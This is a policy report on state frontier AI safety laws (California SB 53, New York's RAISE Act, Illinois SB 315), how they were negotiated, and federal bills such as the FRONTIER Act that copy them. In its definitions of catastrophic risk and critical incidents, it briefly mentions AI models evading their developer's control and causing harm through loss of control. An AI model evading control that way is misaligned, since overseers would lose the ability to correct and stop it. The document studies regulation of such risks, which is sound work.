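# State frontier AI safety laws as templates for federal legislation after an AI incident

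## The state laws and the idea of enacting them federally after an incident

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish safety plans, disclose their risk assessments and report serious incidents to a state agency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which has the same core requirements and adds a yearly outside audit. Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

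State officials and policy researchers have proposed these texts as the basis for a national law. One argument is that if an AI system caused serious harm and Congress wanted to legislate within weeks, federal drafters could hardly write a technical statute from scratch in that time. They could instead use SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which state legislators have already written, negotiated and put into use.

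### What the laws cover

The three laws share a small set of definitions, in nearly the same words. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. This is a total, which 100,000 chips each performing 10^15 operations a second would reach in about eleven and a half days of continuous work. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, developers must also count the computing they spend on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that adjust an existing model. A company that used 0.8 × 10^26 operations on a base model and 0.3 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning would therefore have a frontier model. The sponsor's statement on the Illinois law, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic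 risks*, mentions ChatGPT and Claude as examples.

Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money and had little revenue would have to publish a short report at release and report incidents, but would not have to publish a safety plan.

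Most of these duties extend only to "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A clear example is the risk that a model will coach a small group through making a nerve agent and releasing it in a crowded station. The definition excludes many harms that people worry about. It would not cover a chatbot that contributed to one user's suicide, or a model that repeated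 weapons information already public in much the same form. A market crash would not reach the billion-dollar threshold through lost share value, which does not count as property damage.

A frontier AI framework is a large developer's published safety plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and ties safeguards to them, is one example. SB 53 requires a framework to address ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, the protections it applies when a model crosses one, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company.

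What the company writes under each heading is largely its own choice. SB 53 sets no capability threshold of its own and does not ban the release of dangerous models. It requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, and the state attorney general can sue if it does not, so a company that promises little has few commitments it could be sued for breaking. The main check on weak commitments is publicity, since a developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The model came from the industry's own practice. California's legislators recorded in the act that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers' reporting was still too inconsistent to protect the public.

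Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments in it. Developers must notify the state of any critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model.

### The three laws in outline

The signing date of each state law is a poor guide to when its duties begin. California's SB 53 contains no effective-date clause. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that it became Chapter 138 of the state's 2025 statutes on 29 September 2025, and the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its start date as 1 January 2026.

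New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment, New York State Senate bill *S. 8828*, replaced the earlier article with a new one. It also moved the law's start date from 90 days after enactment to 1 January 2027, which is the date now in the state's code.

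Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor start a year later.

| Law | Duties of large frontier developers only | Duties of all frontier developers | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 |
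| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; whistleblower protection | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the state laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as an addition to an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonized and a de facto national compliance standard, since developers will operate their models in those states as well as everywhere else. The statutes give some support to both views. Their definitions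 of catastrophic risk match almost word for word, but they set different reporting deadlines and send reports to different agencies, and only Illinois makes the audit compulsory.

If Davis Wright Tremaine is right, the leading developers will soon follow these rules nationwide whether or not Congress acts. A federal statute with the same content would then mainly add a single deadline, a federal recipient for the reports and federal enforcement. Those could matter a great deal in an emergency, but they would be a smaller gain than a country without any rules would get from its first frontier AI law.

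### The argument that the text is ready

The idea of using the state laws as a model came partly from the governors who signed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom's signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case. It compares six state bills with European rules, an international set of company commitments and a proposal by the AI developer Anthropic. All of them include a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The most demanding state bills failed, while the modest ones, which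 mirror what companies already did, became law. CSIS concludes that building on the state work could "in theory" speed up national legislation.

There is decent evidence that legislators can reuse the text of these laws in other jurisdictions. New York's legislators replaced much of their own wording with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes, and Illinois modeled its law on the other two. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a federal discussion draft whose frontier-model provisions "closely track" the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state laws gave the drafters a usable starting text even without an emergency, but the drafters changed several definitions and the penalties rather than adopt it as it stood.

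In early December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of these laws in force, and it has been for eleven months, so the laws are "in use" only in a limited sense. New York's law and most of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, and no large developer will owe Illinois an audit before 2028. A federal drafter who copied the audit clause before then would be relying on a requirement that no state had tried.

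SB 53 was negotiated in Sacramento among state legislators, companies and a governor who had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. LegiScan lists two Democratic sponsors and a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. A federal bill would need the consent of people who took no part in those negotiations, including a White House that, according to CSIS, has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A compromise that satisfied AI companies in California may carry over fairly well, since the same companies lobby in Washington, but the political agreement would have to be negotiated again.

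Newsom, Pritzker and CSIS were also all referring to ordinary legislation. The argument for enacting the state laws federally after an incident adds the assumption that bill text is what Congress lacks after a shock. A well-known political science account of such moments only partly supports that assumption.

### Policy windows

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, set out that account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how issues reach the federal government's agenda. He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they must deal with, often because of a disaster or another focusing event. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups draft and debate proposals for years, and those that survive are workable and tolerable to the people who would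 have to vote for them. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and changes of personnel. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives a proposal a chance, and a major change becomes likely when someone joins all three streams while the window is open. Windows close quickly, whether because attention moves on, officials feel they have done enough, or nobody has a proposal ready.

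A drafted statute helps with that last reason. Much of the work on a law like SB 53 went into details that get little public debate: which companies it covers, what they may redact to protect trade secrets, who in government may read the reports, and whether an honest mistake counts as a false statement. Settling any of these from scratch can delay a bill for weeks. SB 53 also has provisions for federal action. The state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, and the act does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it.

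In Kingdon's account, advocates also tend to attach the solution they already have to whatever problem opens the policy window, whether or not it fits. An incident such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could create demand for a law that prevents the next one. SB 53, enacted federally, would require developers to publish plans and report incidents. Whether that is the right remedy depends on what went wrong, which Congress may not know in the first few weeks.

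Political conditions for a federal AI law were changing by late 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm sees bipartisan interest in frontier-model safety but thinks divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members of both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which is meant to assess the causes of an AI failure quickly and inform Congress's response.

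### What Congress has and has not done

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have enacted a binding statute on frontier AI safety. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2 December 2026) described the states as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". The FRONTIER Act, the House bill closest to the state model, was still being revised, and its sponsor had not released the new full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

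The executive branch has been more active. According to CSIS, in June 2026 it issued an order that sets up voluntary government access to models before release, and an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. The directive shows that the government can bind a developer quickly under powers it already has. Neither measure requires a company to publish a safety plan or report an incident.

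Whether the state laws would serve as a template after an incident comes down to four questions.

1. Is the text sound? A quick copy reproduces the faults of the original. If the definitions miss the incidents that actually occur, or if developers can comply with vague plans, Congress would enact those weaknesses for the whole country.
2. Does it transfer? SB 53 relies on California's emergency-services office and attorney general, and the RAISE Act on New York's financial regulator. Federal drafters would have to choose an agency, give it staff and authority, and decide who enforces the law.
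3. What happens to the state laws? Congress could set a federal floor, a minimum that leaves stricter state law in place, or a federal ceiling, which bars states from asking for more. The same safety provisions could strengthen protection in one case and weaken it in the other.
4. Does a crisis help? Urgency might carry a stalled bill through. It might equally produce a harsher law written around the latest event, or a trade in which states lose their powers in return for modest federal duties, or hearings and no law.

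## How the California and New York texts were negotiated

Legislators, companies and governors fought over some of the clauses now in the state laws, but not all of them. The argument for enacting the laws quickly depends on every clause having been vetted this way, so that Congress need not do it. Several of the most contested clauses are no longer in the laws, and New York's governor largely replaced the text that the legislature had spent the spring of 2025 on.

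### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote and California's legislature passed in August 2024. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the bill applied to models that took 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to develop, and to modified versions on which another company had spent $10 million or more.

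The vetoed bill's duties would have started earlier than those of SB 53. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Developers would also have sent their plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)). CSIS adds that the bill would have placed duties on outside auditors and required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

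The AI companies split over SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener accepted some of them. The company then wrote to Governor Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same month to oppose the bill, arguing that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Meta warned that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Three advocacy groups, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had worked for the bill. In their joint statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the decision a setback for responsible AI development.

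Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that these are poor measures of danger, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" even though smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading. He did not dispute the need for a law, agreeing with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and allowing that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act.

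SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test for the heavier duties. A dangerous small model falls outside it, as it would have fallen outside SB 1047, so his main stated objection to SB 1047 applies to SB 53 as well. The two bills differ mainly in how much they require of the companies they cover.

### The working group and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also commissioned a study from a group of academic experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Three of its recommendations bear directly on the law: developers should disclose more about safety, independent experts should test models, and the law should protect employees who report dangers.

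Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a state-run computing cluster for researchers. In July, after the report came out, he added the safety frameworks and incident reports that now form its core. He also added a duty to hire an outside evaluator.

According to CSIS, the legislature removed that last duty over the summer, before sending the bill to the governor. The signed law only requires developers to disclose whether and how they used outside evaluators. It therefore includes two of the three recommendations, but not the one that would have let someone other than the developer check its claims.

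The signed law also dropped a clause on smaller developers. It would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if less wealthy companies, or companies well behind the leaders, began to create substantial catastrophic risk. This was a modest power, because adding those companies to the law would still have taken a new act, but it was the part of the bill that came closest to answering Newsom's complaint about small models. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) shows that the signed law instead lets the state's Department of Technology recommend updates to the definitions.

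Not all the drafting changes favored the companies. The legislature widened SB 53 in the final text by lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50. Wiener had dropped the shutdown duty, the duties on computing clusters and the rules that applied before training when he started again after the veto, so they never appeared in SB 53. CSIS notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has revived the shutdown duty.

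Several accounts attribute these retreats to industry pressure. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), SB 53 became law "after significant changes at the behest of the wealthy and powerful AI developers", and The American Prospect names OpenAI among the companies whose input weakened the bill. These accounts do not document who asked for which clause. OpenAI did publicly urge Newsom in August 2025 to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. SB 53 contains a narrower version of this provision that covers only federal incident-reporting rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

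### The RAISE Act before it reached the governor

New York's bill had a separate origin. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, wanted developers to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents, according to MultiState's summary of his memo. Bores sent drafts to the leading AI companies before he introduced the bill, the second in December 2024. Some responded with "very substantive engagement", he told Transformer for *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, and others gave no feedback. This is good evidence of vetting, but only of the original RAISE text.

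The New York bill lost two of the four items within a week in June 2025. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* dates one print of the bill to 3 June, the next to 9 June and passage to 12 June. The 3 June print from the New York State Senate required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the audit and give the state the full version on request. It also barred retaliation against employees and contractors who reported serious risks. The passed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has neither provision.

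Smaller changes in the same six days also narrowed the bill:

- The earlier print told companies to write a safety protocol before they trained their first frontier model. The passed bill asked for one only before deployment.
- The earlier print let courts look past corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid liability. The passed bill did not.
- Under the earlier print, a developer shared responsibility for a harm that someone else inflicted if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Under the passed bill, its activities had to be a substantial factor, the other person's conduct had to be foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer had to have been able to prevent the harm by reasonable means.

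These changes match what trade groups had asked for. Their letter to legislative leaders, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, was signed by Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the Business Software Alliance, TechFreedom and others. It criticized the yearly audits in particular, saying the delays would hurt new companies most. It also objected to holding developers responsible for misuse by third parties, which it compared to blaming a car manufacturer for every accident on the road. The letter addressed an early draft, and the 9 June print at least partly met both complaints. The groups may have had some influence, but this sequence does not prove it. Bores gave MultiState a different explanation for the whistleblower change, saying his office believed New York labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

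The printed bills show that the legislature cut the audit and the whistleblower section before it passed the act and months before the governor started to negotiate. Summaries of the final law sometimes attribute these cuts to her. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), for example, lists both among the provisions her amendments removed.

The remaining text was still stricter than SB 53. A large developer had to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and could not deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. "Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The AI Alliance, an industry association that promotes open-source AI, argued that developers could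 not foresee every harmful use of their products and that companies might stop offering advanced models in New York, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

### Lobbying between passage and signature

New York governors can take until the end of the year to act on a bill, and companies used the six months to lobby against this one. By August 2025, a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator were backing a veto campaign (Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025)). Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that by November, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group with a16z's support, were pressing Governor Hochul to reject the bill after failing to stop it in the legislature.

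Opponents' spending on this bill is hard to establish. Transformer found advertisements on the social network X warning that overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York tech jobs, but X does not publish what advertisers pay. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found from filings with the state's lobbying commission that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like RAISE. Anthropic registered to lobby in the state for the first time that July.

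Leading the Future, a political action committee, had more than $100 million from backers that include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. San Francisco Public Press reports that the committee ran a three-month campaign on the RAISE Act, donated to Hochul's re-election and publicly attacked one of the bill's authors. The $100 million was the committee's total funding, not spending on this bill. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsors claim that opponents spent "millions" trying to kill or weaken it.

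Supporters of the bill had less money than its opponents. More than 150 parents wrote to Hochul on 12 December urging her to sign it without changes, according to press coverage collected by The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group.

### The rewrite toward California's text

In the second week of December, Hochul returned the bill with its whole text crossed out and replaced with near-verbatim SB 53 language, according to sources who had seen the document and were cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). According to MultiState, the alternative was reportedly a veto. Bores and the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, had wanted to treat California's law as a floor, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). After what first looked like a stalemate, they accepted California's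 text as the base and won some additions. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, little more than a week after the rewrite became public.

The reason she gave in her signing memo was that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The criticism had some merit. The passed bill's ban on deployment relied on the phrase "unreasonable risk" without defining it. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) classed the ban as strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, but that label is debatable, since a court would have had to ask whether the risk was unreasonable. The rewrite made the act more specific about which topics a safety plan must cover, but deleted the vague ban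 instead of clarifying it.

Lawmakers then had to pass the agreed changes as a separate bill. They introduced it on 6 January 2026, and the second chamber passed it on 11 March, Pozza and colleagues report. The table compares the act the legislature passed in June 2025 with the version now in the state's code.

| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky models | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent rule |
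| Companies with the full duties | More than $100 million spent in total on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing; also smaller models distilled from these at a cost above $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning |
| Harm threshold | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
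| Reporting clock | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Distillation, in the third row, means training a small model on a larger one's output until it performs about as well. The passed bill covered a large company's small distilled model, which can fall outside the final act. The change in the company test affects start-ups. One that had spent $300 million on training and earned $50 million a year would have owed every duty under the passed bill, but owes only the lighter ones under the final act.

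The amendment also removed some powers that matter in an emergency. The passed bill gave the attorney general access to the unredacted safety protocol on request and let her ask a court for an injunction. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) contains no such right of access, and its enforcement section provides only for civil penalties, although Gluck still lists injunctions in the comparison chart. The amendment narrowed the definition of a reportable incident too. The passed bill required a report if thieves copied a model's weights and the theft was clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The final act requires one only if the theft leads to death or injury.

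In other respects California's text was stronger. It added a requirement that companies assess the risks from internal use of their models and regularly send the state summaries of the results. It covers models that evade their developer's control, which the June definition of critical harm did not mention as a separate category. It also removed the demanding causation test that the legislature had written in the week of passage, and requires only that the model would "materially contribute" to the harm.

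The sponsors' additions are mostly about enforcement. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. They also got a higher penalty for repeat violations, where Hochul had reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Finally, they got a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, including new reporting requirements. California's agency has no comparable power, Cooley notes. That office may be the most useful part of the final New York act for a federal drafter, because it allows the law to change without another round of bargaining.

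### How far the bargain would carry to Congress

This history gives reason to hope that Congress could pass this text quickly. New York's governor and the bill's sponsors agreed within days once they started from California's wording, after six months without progress on the sponsors' own text. Opponents accepted the result. Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the state, thanked Hochul on the day she signed and called alignment with California a positive step (*Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*, 2025). Much of what companies found intolerable in 2024 and 2025 is gone, and their lawyers have already reviewed the definitions that remain.

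New York's negotiations are a limited guide to what Congress would do after an incident. The state's negotiators had a year-end deadline, a bill that had already passed and a governor who could veto it. Congress would have the urgency, but no passed bill awaiting a possible veto. Tech:NYC welcomed the law as a way to reduce conflicting state rules "in the absence of federal action". In Washington, the same companies could ask for an end to state regulation, which no state can offer, and the state bargain did not settle what they would give in return.

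There is also a good case that a shocked public would accept stricter rules than the text contains. Majorities in both legislatures voted for them, passing SB 1047 in California and the deployment bar in New York, and the governors decided what survived. These votes are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, since legislators who expect a governor to bargain may vote for more than they hope to keep. But the bargaining took place when no AI system had caused a catastrophe, and the companies' main argument was that the harms were speculative. In their letter, the trade groups called the bill premature and its benefits unproven. That argument would be much harder to make in the weeks after a disaster.

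Critics had pointed out the gap before the serious incidents of 2026. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) while the June version of RAISE was awaiting Hochul's decision. It argued for that bill's rules on reasonable safeguards and unreasonable risk because they would give the public recourse against a company that failed to protect it. The group also wanted a federal agency with the authority to set and enforce safety standards.

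Later events suggest that the cuts depended on when and where the bills were negotiated as much as on their substance. Illinois made the yearly audit compulsory in July 2026, within seven months of New York's deal, although California and New York had both dropped it. The text that survived in those two states was therefore not the most that opponents could ever accept. Gounardes returned to the subject in May 2026 with a bill on third-party verification (New York State Senate, 2026). In Congress, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan) closely follows the state definition of an incident but does not require that stolen weights or loss of control caused an injury.

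It is therefore fair to call the disclosure rules "vetted," but not the law as a complete response to an incident. The stricter clauses are already drafted, and Congress could copy New York's ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk as easily as its framework requirement. A federal copy would have the same unsolved problem as the June bill, which did not define unreasonable risk and gave no agency the job of judging it before release. A court would have considered the question only if the attorney general sued.

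## Federal bills that copy the state safety-plan and disclosure rules

By July 2026, House members of both parties had put much of the state text into a federal bill. Comparing its clauses with the state laws can show what Congress keeps, what it changes and what goes wrong when drafters turn a state law into a federal one.

### The proposals of 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House Republican Policy Committee, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Sponsors circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. The 269-page draft covered schools, job losses, research funding and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. Obernolte had long wanted federal law to displace state AI laws, and Trahan had favored more oversight. Trahan came to support a joint bill because of Mythos,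 an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

The draft took much of its vocabulary from the states. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists defined terms such as catastrophic risk, critical safety incident, frontier AI framework and large frontier developer, all of which appear in the state laws. Bullock describes some of the transparency provisions as lifted "almost verbatim" from SB 53.

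Industry groups liked the draft better than consumer and labor groups did. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Business Software Alliance, which had signed the 2025 letter against New York's early bill, and the Information Technology Industry Council as supporters. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO attacked the clause displacing state laws. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

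OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules the same month. It called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states adopt matching rules first and Congress then makes them national. In 2024 the company had opposed SB 1047 partly because it thought frontier rules should come from the federal government, but by 2026 it was treating state laws as a route to a federal one.

The Great American AI Act was too broad to move as a single bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors divided it. The parts assigned to the Science Committee cleared that committee in July. The frontier-model rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to two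 committees, Energy and Commerce and Science. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. That schedule is slow for a bill whose sponsors agreed on the text, which suggests that an emergency bill would have to stay narrow or House leaders would have to let it bypass the committees.

In November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her co-author, Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes, Lau and colleagues write, citing Politico. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. The same month Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Beyer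 also co-chairs the new House AI safety caucus. The outline lists aims but contains no statutory language, so the bill still has to be drafted.

Both versions of the FRONTIER Act will expire if they are not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. After that, Congress could respond to an incident with either version only if its sponsors reintroduced it. The new House will have a Democratic majority, so Trahan's version probably has better prospects there than the July text.

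### Arguments over copying

The simplest argument for copying the state rules is that people who disagree about other parts of AI policy already accept them. Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told a conference in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, and that Congress could move quickly on them. Trahan's office said the package would federalize the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

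Bullock thinks a federal copy would be worth having even though state laws already bind the same companies. He sees its advantage in rulemaking, an agency's power to write binding detail after the statute passes. SB 53 has no such mechanism for the quality of safety plans, so a company can comply with a document that has something under every heading but little substance. His example is Elon Musk's xAI, whose published framework he calls "barebones", and he sees no realistic way to use SB 53 to make the company match its competitors. New York's financial regulator has some power to write rules, but he doubts that it could regulate California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

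He also argues that the federal government will have to handle any severe national security problems AI creates within ten years, or even two, because the states lack the resources and authority. An agency cannot build the expertise for this in days or months, so he thinks Congress should start now with modest duties that federal staff can learn from.

The weak point in this argument is that the Commerce Department would do the work, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock acknowledges this but answers that the legal structure would still exist if political will developed later. He cites the export control directive of June 2026, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. The government used powers that were not designed for AI, gave the company no due process, and appeared to have been caught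 by surprise.

Even so, Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good. He objected mainly to the breadth of its preemption clause, which would also have displaced stronger laws that states might pass later. He worried too that once Congress had finally acted, it would leave a 2026 framework in place indefinitely while the technology changed. Some House Democrats thought the draft was too weak. Bullock reasonably asked them which other federal bill was more ambitious, and found few.

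The capacity argument supports copying state law soon, but it counts against waiting for an incident to do so. The deadlines in the 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) show why. If the president signed the bill on 1 February 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 31 July to write the rules on safety plans, and companies would not need to have plans until 1 February 2028, though the duty to publish a transparency report would apply immediately. SB 53 took full effect about three months after it was signed, largely because no agency had to write rules first. Congress could shorten the federal deadlines, but it would lose some of the detail that Bullock considers the main reason to have a federal law.

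### Which companies the bill would cover

The June draft kept the states' threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). State law has no revenue test for the lighter tier, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft required more than $50 million in revenue.

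The July text dropped the revenue test for ordinary frontier developers and changed the one for large developers. A large frontier developer is now one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. Development spending covers training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. Developers in a third tier, "very large," have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, and must also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

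A lab that has trained a frontier model, earns $200 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI over three years would have only the lighter duties in California, where the revenue threshold is $500 million a year, and would not owe a safety plan. The FRONTIER Act counts revenue and spending over three years. The lab's $600 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending exceed the Act's minimums of $50 million and $1 billion, so it would be a large frontier developer. It would have to publish and follow a framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an auditor every year. It would fall far short of the "very large" tier.

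The change does not always widen coverage, because a company is covered only if it meets both tests. The hypothetical companies below have all trained a frontier model.

| Company | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Lab with $200 million in yearly revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years | Lighter duties | Large developer |
| Industrial group with $20 billion in yearly revenue and $400 million in AI spending over three years | Large developer | Lighter duties |
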